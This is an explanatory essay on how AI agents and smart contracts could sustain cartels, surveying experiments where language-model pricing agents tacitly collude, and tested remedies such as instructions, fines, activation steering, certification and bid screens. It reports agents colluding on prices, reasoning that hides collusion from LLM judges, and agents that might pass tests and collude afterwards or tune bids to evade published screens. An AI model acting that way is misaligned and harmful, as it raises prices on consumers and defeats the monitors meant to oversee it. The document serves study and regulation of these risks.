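Companies could also bind themselves with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically. They usually run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) describes how a cartel might use them. In one example, four companies each pay ten tokens into a smart contract, which redistributes the tokens according to how well each company behaves and makes cheats pay in more.

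For the ten sellers, cheating pays about $612 more than keeping the agreement. A deposit larger than that removes the incentive to cheat if the contract always detects cheating. If it detects only half of all cheating, the deposit has to exceed $1,224. The deposit would work even if courts refused to enforce the agreement, because the sellers have already handed over the money.

Schrepel also imagines five food distributors whose contract expels any member that sells 20% below the agreed price for more than a week. A milder version cuts off the cheat's access to shared information and raises its fees. Members can watch each other closely on the blockchain (Schrepel's "visibility effect"), while outsiders see very little (the "opacity effect"). Schrepel cites research finding that about half of all cartels end because of internal conflict, mostly after a member cheats. Better monitoring could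 prevent much of that.

Even so, Schrepel expects cartels to become more common and more profitable but not necessarily to last longer, because smart contracts also make it easy to leave. A company might set its contract to withdraw it from the cartel if another member's sales rise by more than 30%, assuming that only cheating could explain such a jump. But the member's sales might also jump because a competitor's warehouse burned down. People would discuss this and carry on, whereas the contract would end the company's membership. Smart contracts are also hard to change once running, so members have to foresee such problems.

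Besides refusing to enforce a banned commitment, the law could let members who forfeit a deposit sue to get it back, which would make deposits much less useful to a cartel. However, a member who sued would have to admit to joining the cartel, and might not know whom to sue if the others used pseudonyms. A deposit held by a known provider of personal agents would be easier to recover.

### How close are today's agents?

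These results assume that agents can read each other's code, that the code they read is the code that runs, and that nobody changes it before the deal is done. Today's agents only partly meet these conditions.

Nobody can read the neural network behind a personal agent the way they can read a program, but the agent can write a short program to bargain for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Much stronger models have appeared since.

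Reading doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each translator's agent holds if it judges that the other program follows the same rule, and suppose that judgement is correct with probability r. If both follow the rule, each translator expects

200r² + (300 − 100)r(1 − r) = 200r dollars

because one agent sometimes undercuts by mistake while the other holds. A translator whose agent always undercuts expects 300(1 − r) dollars. At 88% accuracy, following the rule brings $176 and always undercutting $36. The agreement holds as long as r is above 60%. This assumes that the two agents' errors are independent and equally likely for every program, though, and a program that somebody wrote to mislead would be harder to judge than those in the test.

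Verifying which program runs is harder. Maria's agent could show Tom's a program that holds the price and then run one that undercuts. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, leaving aside random strategies, if both sides can change what they do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the translators' case, both would undercut. Testing an agent beforehand helps only if it can't tell a test from a real deal.

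Code can also change between deals. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, language models rewrote their programs each round after seeing the program their opponent had used in the previous one. A translator's agent that relied on another agent's code from last week could therefore be wrong about what that agent will do now, just as a person can be wrong to rely on an old promise.

A public blockchain solves part of the problem, because everyone can inspect a smart contract and nobody can easily alter it. But the contract acts only on the information it receives. If Tom privately gives a client a discount in cash, the contract has no record of it. A household can also still shop at a supermarket that its agent has committed to boycott.

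Relying on a large provider may be the most realistic way to meet all three conditions. If Maria and Tom use the same company's agents, that company can inspect both programs, run them on its own servers and prevent late changes. Tennenholtz's model also has a single computer run everyone's programs. Agents could then make binding commitments without understanding each other's code, as long as their users trust the provider. This is again a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and regulators can easily find the company at the hub.

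### Banning the promise or the ability to make it

A law against particular commitments would forbid translators to fix their rates but let them use the same technology to share an office. Investigators would have to establish what each program does, which could be easier than reconstructing a private conversation if they can obtain the code. But two agents might download the same matching program from a public website without exchanging a message. If the law banned that program's code, programs that rely on proof or simulation could reach the same result with different code.

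The alternative is to forbid the tools that make such commitments possible, such as by barring agents from reading each other's code or accepting forfeitable deposits. Investigators wouldn't have to judge each deal separately, but the ban would also block harmless deals. For example, ten households that all wanted to share the cost of a solar array couldn't use a deposit to secure the agreement.

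Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, show that removing an option can leave people better off overall. In their stylised example, two parties choose AI models to bargain for them, and one can also use a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards its user. When the platform forbids the tool, the combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the payoff of the party that loses it falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85.

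In their second example, which uses results from bargaining between real language models, limiting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model available, the parties could settle on a worse result than with no restriction. A scheme that recommended models and rewarded both parties for accepting them produced a larger gain, about 30%. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that a ban requires control over the tools and may block legitimate uses or encourage people to evade it.

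A rule that made agents slightly less transparent to each other might have no effect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful ones spread. They varied transparency, meaning the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the opponent's signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, none of the populations reached full cooperation at 47% transparency, but all of them did at 48%. When programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 14%, or 7% with a different kind of signal. Cutting transparency from 90% to 50% would therefore have made no difference in either case. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy programs, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for commercial agents.

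Secrecy would also make it harder for regulators and security teams to audit agents' code, which is partly why Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour readable programs. A rule could let auditors see an agent's code while hiding it from other agents, but honest agents would then find it harder to prove that they will keep their word.

A narrower rule would guarantee that people can always leave a coalition, by barring agents from making commitments to other members that their principals can't cancel. The rule achieves little if Maria has to announce her departure, because Tom's program will undercut as soon as it learns of it. But if Maria and Tom can each override their agents without the other finding out before the deal is done, Duclaux and colleagues' result applies and the agreement collapses. The rule would also have to ban Schrepel's deposits, since they punish people for leaving.

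This rule would affect some coalitions much more than others. The ten sellers' cartel would struggle to hold together, because each seller can triple its profit by cheating. The ten people who buy vegetables together would probably stay, because each gains $2.50 in the group and 25 cents alone. A boycott would be somewhere in between, since a household that secretly shops at the supermarket still benefits if the others force prices down. The rule could still allow promises to the other side of a deal, so a farm that had planted ten crates' worth of vegetables could hold its customers to their orders.

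A secret right to leave would also need protection against the provider. A company that runs every member's agent can see which members have overridden their agents, and could tell the rest of the coalition or quietly give those members worse deals next time.

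## Do AI agents collude in experiments, and what has stopped them?

In simulated markets, AI agents often charge more than they would if they were competing, even when nobody tells them to cooperate. Large fines have lowered these prices, and a plain instruction not to collude has also lowered them for some models. But nearly all the experiments involve two to five agents that sell for companies, so they are weak evidence of how 10,000 agents that bargain for residents would behave.

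### Programs that learned to collude

The best-known early experiment dates from 2020, when Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two simple learning programs set prices against each other. Later studies reuse their market. Each unit costs a seller $1, and customers favour the cheaper product without all abandoning the dearer one. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single period, both charge $1.47. To maximise their joint profit, both would charge about $1.92. Researchers often measure how far profits have moved from the first outcome towards the second:

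profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (maximum joint profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means competition, and a gain of 1 means a perfect cartel.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. At first it mostly tried prices at random. It updated the estimates based on what it earned and gradually settled on the prices with the highest estimates. The programs had no way to communicate, yet they learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut its price.

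In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran such programs again, and prices rose 73% of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximizes joint profit. When Tran and Yu forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money on the cut.

Q-learning needs a lot of training, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) counted their programs as trained only once their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. That final stage alone would take 274 years for a shop that changed its prices daily. Real pricing software can learn faster, and there is some evidence that it can raise margins in actual markets. A 2024 study of German petrol stations, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms did so only where all the local competitors used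 them.

### Language models need no practice

A language model is trained on text about price wars and cartels, so it can set sensible prices from the first day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4 could collude tacitly if they kept written notes. Newer models that reason before they answer can collude tacitly without notes.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* paired two copies of a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and told each to maximise its user's long-run profit. Both started near the competitive price. Over 300 periods and 20 runs, the average price was $1.67 and the profit gain was 0.44. An explicit instruction to collude raised the gain to 0.61. Random demand swings of up to 50%, which might have made cheating harder to notice, made hardly any difference. Two copies of OpenAI's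 much stronger GPT-5.4 reached a gain of only 0.20 (margin of error 0.16).

Keppo and colleagues used a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and told both copies to value the next period's profit at 95% of the current one's. Prices settled in all ten runs, at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When they told the copies to care only about the current period, the price was $1.47.

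Sellers can also collude by dividing up products. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had two language-model agents choose how much of two goods to produce, and each agent soon specialised in the good it could make more cheaply. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated this with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They measured how much each agent specialised and how much one agent dominated each good, then compared the results with what competition would produce. By this measure, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion.

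Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents and warns that habits harmless in one agent may add up to something worse in many. A Chinese digest of the research, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that agents built on the same model behaved very similarly and colluded on prices through public signals, without direct communication. Agents that can write to each other may not need such signals. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with competing agents in Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which AI agents run vending machines.

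### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

Two sellers might both charge $1.80 because each expects the other to punish a price cut, or because both have misjudged the market. In the second case, either could earn more by cutting its price, so the high price might collapse as soon as one of them tried.

Tran and Yu test for this by copying a running market. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10% for a single period, say from $1.81 to $1.63, and then compare the rival's next price with and without the cut. A rival that fully matches the cut also charges $1.63. Even a seller that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the forced cut, so Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the forced cut is unprofitable.

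They trained small language models, mostly a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn more. What the models learned depended on whom they trained against:

- Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup, close to the competitive one, and to ignore their rival.
- Models that trained against a program that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but never to punish a cut.
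- Models that trained against a program that kept undercutting them mostly learned to match its cuts.

Tran and Yu then paired the trained models with copies of themselves. Pairs trained against either the copying program or the undercutter could end up charging $2 and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Four of the nine pairs trained against the undercutter enforced that price, but none of the three trained against the copying program did. Enforcement was weak even in those four, since price cuts of up to 5% tended to be profitable.

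None of the language models learned on its own that a price war would stop the undercutter, because they hardly ever tried one. In each of the nine training runs, the model responded to roughly 40,000 price cuts and started a price war 5 to 23 times. When Tran and Yu forced price wars in a tenth of the responses and rewarded the model accordingly, it learned to wage them, but mostly in situations like those in which they had been forced.

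Models without this special training punished even less. Tran and Yu tested nine as sellers, and only GPT-5.2 reliably punished a price cut. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. Many of the others seemed to follow crude rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied every money amount by ten, which should change nothing, six of seven agents priced differently relative to their costs.

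Keppo and colleagues think why agents overcharge matters less than the price, because customers pay the same either way. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. A ban on punishing rivals for cutting prices would not stop two agents from overcharging by mistake, and better software might fix that without any ban.

### Which differences break collusion?

In most of the pairs described so far, the two sellers were identical. Keppo and colleagues changed one seller at a time to see whether they would still collude. The table gives average prices in a market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about $1.92.

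| The two sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see each other's past prices | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both interested only in current profit | $1.47 | $1.05 |

DeepSeek's collusion was fragile, since differences in patience or data removed more than half of its price increase. GPT-5-mini's prices fell too, but stayed above the price that would have maximised joint profit. It also charged far too little when told to care only about current profit, so it may have been following its instructions to extremes without working out the most profitable price. Keppo and colleagues ran only five tests per condition with GPT-5-mini.

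Collusion nearly disappeared when DeepSeek faced a Q-learning program. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. DeepSeek kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program didn't respond.

Differences between language models do much less to reduce collusion. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model competed with the 14-billion-parameter version, the price was still $1.78, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's lead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that models from different companies divided the market about as much as identical ones. Requiring competing sellers to use different brands of language model would therefore probably achieve little.

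Adding sellers also weakens collusion, but less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues put the price 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. All these percentages use $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price falls. In their market it is the price p that solves

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where 1 is the unit cost, 0.25 reflects how reluctant customers are to switch, and s is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller at that price. Each seller's share shrinks as others enter, so p falls too. If nothing else about the market changed, the comparison looks like this.

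| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The three sellers charged exactly the price that would maximise their joint profit. The five sellers never settled on a common price. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in each run's final period, so most of their customers may have paid more. The five may not have been colluding, but they weren't fully competing either.

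### Instructions, fines and changes to the model

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. This worked for GPT-5.4 in *Collusion Risks*, where the profit gain fell from 0.20 to 0.00 and the price settled at the competitive level of $1.47. In Keppo and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini cut its price too far, to $1.04, barely more than its costs. The small DeepSeek model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 when told to avoid collusion. Its profits also fell, so both sellers and customers were worse off.

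Instructions did little to stop market division. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each firm a written constitution prohibiting it, but the share of runs with severe collusion fell only from 50% to 44%. GPT-5 Mini, the model that overreacted in the pricing test, divided the market more with the constitution than without it. Perhaps it treated high prices as collusion but specialising in one product as ordinary business.

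Keppo and colleagues point out that even where an instruction prevents collusion, firms may have no incentive to include it, and regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

The effect of fines has depended heavily on their size. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the model acted as a "warden" that could fine both sellers but was instructed to fine them as little as possible. It took about 4% of their profits, and the profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. When there were three sellers, the gain was higher with the warden (0.31) than without it (0.15), though the margins of error overlap.

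The fines in *Institutional AI* were much larger, and the firms knew about them in advance. After each round, an automatic monitor checked public data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. The first offence brought a warning, and further offences brought fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could be suspended from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and how to improve it.

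Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and average collusion fell for all six combinations of models. The published rules rarely deterred the agents by themselves, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which penalties should deter:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose two firms each earn $70 per round by competing and $100 by colluding, so Δπ is $30. A fine of 4% costs a colluding firm $4 and can't deter it, even if detection is certain. A fine of 35% deters it if the chance of detection is at least 86%, and a fine of 100% deters it if the chance is at least 30%. This may explain why the warden had so little effect.

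The study probably overstates how much competition improved, because the monitor penalised specialisation and dominance of a product, which were also the researchers' measures of collusion. A firm could therefore improve its score by producing a more even mix of goods without competing any harder. The firms' total profits fell by 16%, but fines account for some of that. Enforcement was also easy because there were only two firms, both known, and everyone could see their output figures.

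A third approach changes the model itself. *Collusion Risks* searched past games for the 50 moments that most promoted collusion and the 50 that most promoted competition. It recorded the small DeepSeek model's internal values as the model reasoned at those moments, averaged them within each group, and subtracted the competitive average from the collusive one. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the model's internal values during new games lowered the average price to $1.49 and the profit gain to 0.01. Adding the difference instead raised the profit gain to 0.78.

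The model's written reasoning gave almost no sign of these changes. The researchers asked a language model to judge from this reasoning whether the seller was colluding. It put the probability between 32% and 34% both when the seller was competing and when it was colluding heavily. They tried seven judges in all, and none tracked the change in behaviour.

The adjustment also worked on larger Qwen3 models, but a company could switch it off after an inspection. The paper therefore proposes certifying each agent together with its exact instructions, and cancelling the certificate if the company changes either. Examiners would use secret, frequently updated tests with many kinds of opponent, and would judge the agent by its prices and profits, not by what it writes. Nobody has tried such a scheme yet. An agent that recognised a test could compete during it and collude afterwards, as Volkswagen's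 diesel cars reduced their emissions only in the laboratory.

### Larger groups and agents for individuals

In the pricing experiments, sellers have to guess what their rivals will do, which gets harder with each additional seller. The 10,000 residents' agents wouldn't have to guess, because they could sign a joint commitment or let one provider coordinate them. So the weaker collusion among five sellers is little evidence that a large coalition would struggle to collude.

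Anthropic's experiments include a much larger group that worked together openly. According to 冷眸, 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discussed their progress in a shared forum. Coordinated agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. The coordinated group produced about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Where both groups searched the same code, they needed about the same effort to find each flaw. Still, the coordinated agents divided up the work and developed specialities without anyone assigning them.

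Groups did worse when each agent held only part of the information they needed. The best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. A residents' coalition faces a similar problem, because each agent knows only its own principal's lowest acceptable price. Krier's bargaining club would avoid most of this problem by having software collect the prices, so the agents wouldn't have to work out the answer by discussion.

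In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods for individual people on the company's Slack. The agents listed items, made offers and closed deals without consulting the people they represented, who couldn't step in once trading had started. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and people exchanged real goods based on the deals made in one of them. Each agent traded for one person, so the experiment tested delegation rather than coalitions.

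The tested remedies may also work differently on personal agents. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to tell its pricing agent not to collude, but a household has a reason to leave that instruction out if a buying coalition saves it money. The agent's provider could add the instruction for every user, but the provider would then be deciding which coalitions its users may join.

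## Could collusion be detected among agents that coordinate instantly?

Investigators with access to agents' records could reconstruct a deal that took a second about as well as one that took a month. Proving that a deal existed is harder, because two agents built on the same model may quote the same price without any contact. A test that can't distinguish such agents from a cartel will lead to many false accusations. Speed matters mainly because it changes how many sellers can keep a cartel together.

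### How many sellers can collude?

Economists usually begin with n identical sellers who set prices again and again. Together they could earn a monopoly profit of π per period, or π/n each. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π once, but then everybody competes and nobody earns anything. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, keeping to the high price is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating doesn't pay as long as this is at least π, which means

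δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, restates the condition for n sellers to collude as an interest rate of at most 1/(n − 1) per period. Less interest builds up over a shorter period, so faster pricing lets more sellers collude. At 5% a year, the condition allows collusion among up to 21 sellers who change their prices once a year, about 7,300 who change them daily, or about 630 million who change them every second.

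No market has 630 million sellers, so this condition hardly limits the size of a cartel of fast agents. A cartel that meets it could last but might never form, because the same sellers could also keep competing. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory doesn't predict which will happen. To form a cartel, thousands of sellers would first have to settle on a price, which the five language-model sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested never managed to do.

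Iacobucci (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Anticompetitive Counterfactuals, and Antitrust Law*, expects pricing software to detect and punish price cuts at once, which could keep prices high even in markets with many sellers. Blocking a merger would then do little for customers, because prices would be high with or without it. A size cap on sellers' coalitions would also do little, since a hundred small coalitions might keep prices as high as one large one. Iacobucci makes an exception for large one-off contracts with sealed bids, where a seller who undercuts the others gets the whole gain before they can respond.

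### When sellers can't see who cheated

All this assumes that every seller sees every price. Ivaldi and colleagues also describe a market in which two sellers see only their own sales, and customers sometimes stay away at random. A seller with no customers can't tell whether demand has vanished or the other seller has undercut it. If it never retaliates, the other can undercut it freely, so it has to start price wars, sometimes by mistake. If customers stay away 20% of the time, the sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to collude, instead of 0.5. If customers stay away more than half the time, collusion is impossible.

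When information is noisy, faster reactions can also make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that have the same effect when partners see each other perfectly: lower interest rates, more frequent moves and prompter reports. With noise, their effects differ. Suppose two partners judge each other by news that arrives at random. If the news is good, such as a new customer, partners who act every second nearly always see nothing, and a second without a new customer is no evidence of cheating. They can't tell when to punish, so cooperation fails. If the news is bad, such as a complaint, they can punish when it arrives, and some cooperation survives.

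*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a stronger result for two sellers of the same product who see only its market price. That price depends on their total sales and on random events that move it continuously, so neither can tell who oversold. If both can react quickly enough, they can't collude at all, even if they can pay each other compensation.

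A brief look at a noisy price reveals little about whether anyone is cheating. The effect of cheating grows in proportion to time, while random noise grows with the square root of time. Suppose a full day of cheating shifts the evidence by three times its usual random variation, which is hard to miss. An hour of cheating then shifts it by only 0.6 times the usual hourly variation, and a second by 0.01 times. Sellers who decide every second whether to start a price war will start so many by mistake that they lose everything they gained by colluding. They would do better to wait for the whole day's evidence, but a seller that can react sooner will cheat before the day ends. If prices have been high all morning, it can sell extra in the afternoon with little risk of setting off a price war.

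The companies that fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, first agreed on a target price, but when prices fell they could only accuse each other of cheating. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The monthly figures showed which companies had cheated and averaged out random fluctuations.

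Some laboratory evidence also supports the theory. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had people play a repeated quantity-setting game and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. When the players saw only noisy prices, quick reactions no longer helped them collude.

Personal agents could easily copy the lysine cartel's solution. Agents that share a provider or trade through a public blockchain already have accurate records of what each member did. Noise therefore protects customers mostly from agents that can only watch each other from outside. The cartels that gain most from speed are also likely to have the most complete evidence of their own collusion.

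Buyers and authorities can add noise on purpose. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes how a Japanese ministry began to score bids partly on quality. If the bidders were competing, this should have raised prices, but prices fell, apparently because the scores were subjective and a cartel could no longer be sure its chosen bidder would win. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they hadn't committed to. A similar rule could keep sellers' agents from seeing each other's prices second by second, but shoppers' agents need those prices to find the cheapest offer.

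### Acting alike without agreeing

If a hundred landlords' agents all raise the rent by 4% on the same morning, they may have formed a cartel, or each may have read the same inflation figures and drawn the same conclusion.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in games that sometimes reward players for making the same choice. The models made similar choices even without a reward for doing so. Like people, they adjusted how similar their choices were when matching was rewarded, but they were worse than people at staying different when difference was rewarded. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. In the market-division experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and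 colleagues, however, mixed pairs did about as well as identical ones, perhaps because they had many rounds in which to adapt to each other.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured the resemblance in auctions. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions, and had the resulting 60 agents bid for 200 rounds without communicating. After removing the effect of everything the agents could observe about each order, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of two agents built on the same model, and 0.0001 between those of agents built on different models. The resemblance faded at higher temperature settings, which make a model's answers more random. A regulator could in principle require a higher temperature, but each agent's bids would then become more erratic.

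Ordinary bidders in a real market can have correlations far higher than 0.053. Xu and colleagues also studied 24 days of auctions in which specialised companies bid to assemble the next batch of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms to 5% of ordinary pairs of bidders, a screen there could flag only correlations above a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. More data wouldn't lower that threshold, because the bidders do behave alike. The two auctions are different, so the comparison is rough, but a screen that ignored correlations of 0.5 would miss agents whose only link was a shared model.

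Reading the agents' written reasoning may not be enough to detect collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, language models that read the reasoning couldn't tell collusion from competition. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether such reasoning was accurate. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers, and the study compared the influences each model described with those its prices actually followed. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account and still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model openly described cooperative aims but misdescribed what drove its prices.

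An investigator could have caught that model by reading its reasoning, but not by checking its accuracy. GPT-5 shows a different problem, which is that an agent may truthfully write that it matched its rival's price to avoid a price war. That reasoning describes tacit collusion, which is usually lawful.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), American plaintiffs have also needed more than parallel conduct before they can demand a defendant's documents. Chassang and Kawai add that suspicious bids alone often give no grounds for legal action. Tenants who noticed the 4% rise might therefore need evidence of an agreement to obtain the logs that would show whether there was one.

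### Bids that no competitor would make

The most convincing screens look for conduct that would make no sense for a competitor, whatever its costs. Chassang and Kawai describe one based on rebidding in Japanese public works auctions. Some contracts have a secret maximum price, and if every bid exceeds it, the companies bid again. In data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids had almost tied. Competitors who almost tie should swap places about half the time, as the second- and third-lowest bidders did. The most likely explanation is that a cartel had chosen the winner in advance and the others bid only to make the auction look competitive.

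A related screen measures how often losing bids fall just above the winning bid. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that winning bids in Japan tended to have few losing bids just above them. The winners could therefore have bid higher and still won. A competitor might occasionally miss that chance, but would not keep missing it over many auctions.

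The same approach can reveal how a cartel divides its market. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed that each school district's existing milk supplier should keep the contract. At least 75% of the bidders who narrowly won there were existing suppliers, compared with about 20% of those who narrowly lost. Elsewhere in Ohio the two figures were similar, at about 50% and 43%, as expected if chance decides close contests.

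Authorities often use screens to choose whom to investigate more closely. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites Harrington and Imhof's 2022 work on how suspicious patterns in prices and bids can guide audits. It also cites screens that work outside the country that supplied their training data, and screens that remain useful when only some bidders collude.

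Collusion tests that rely on losing bids could be used where freelancers' agents quote for jobs on a single platform, because the platform could record every losing quote. They wouldn't work for households' grocery orders, since a shopper makes no losing bids.

Screens also stop catching cartels that learn how they work. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed Japanese companies after an intervention against bid-rigging. Their later bids passed the test that had exposed them, but other evidence suggested they were still colluding and hiding it. Agents could adapt much faster because they can run a published screen on their own bids before submitting them. Keeping the screen secret and checking some agents at random would help.

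### When most alarms are false

Most coalitions of personal agents will probably be harmless, so even an accurate screen would be unreliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 coalitions are unlawful, and a screen catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 unlawful coalitions and 495 lawful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful coalitions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
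| Lawful coalitions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 coalitions the screen flags, only 95, or 16%, have broken the law. For most flagged coalitions to be lawbreakers, the screen would have to flag fewer than 1% of lawful coalitions.

A second screen with the same error rates, applied to those 590 coalitions, would keep about 90 unlawful and 25 lawful ones, so 78% of those still flagged would be unlawful. But this holds only if the two screens' errors are independent. Agents that resemble each other merely because they share a model would probably set off both.

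*Data Driven Regulation*, the working-paper version of Chassang, Kawai and colleagues' study of isolated winners, proposes "safe tests", which competitive bidders are certain to pass. If such a test existed for agents, every group it flagged would be colluding, although some cartels would also pass. The Japanese auctions have clear rules and years of recorded bids, which make it possible to work out what a competitor would never do. Nobody has worked this out for coalitions that bargain over pollution or rent.

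The faster agents form coalitions, the more false alarms there would be. If they formed ten million short-lived coalitions a day, the same screen would wrongly flag 495,000 of them, too many for officials to examine by hand. If officials instead penalized every flagged coalition automatically, 84% of the penalties would fall on coalitions that had done nothing wrong.

### Auditing one agent's decisions

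An audit can test for collusion without determining whether sellers made an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator test a seller's own pricing data to see whether its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given the market conditions it faced. The test measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with some other price.

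In the two-seller market from the pricing experiments, each unit costs $1 and the competitive price is $1.47. If both sellers charge $1.80, each earns about 33 cents per potential customer. A seller that charged $1.61 while its rival stayed at $1.80 would earn about 36 cents, or 11% more. A seller that charges $1.80 month after month therefore has high regret and fails the audit. If both charge $1.47, neither could earn more by changing its price alone, so both pass. A seller can't defend the higher price by saying it feared retaliation, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed.

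The regulator also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The original audit required sellers to try every price now and then, which would fail honest sellers who prefer $2.99 to $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst about any price a seller never tries. It also explains why an audit should check more than whether one fixed price would have earned more over the whole period. In one constructed market, two sellers pass that easier test while charging above the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds.

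The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. If each unit cost $1.38, the competitive price in this market would be $1.80, so a seller whose real cost is $1 could charge $1.80 and pass by appearing to have costs of $1.38. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs that had learned to overcharge. The programs failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow, accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range extended far above the true figure. A regulator would therefore have to investigate what costs are reasonable in that industry.

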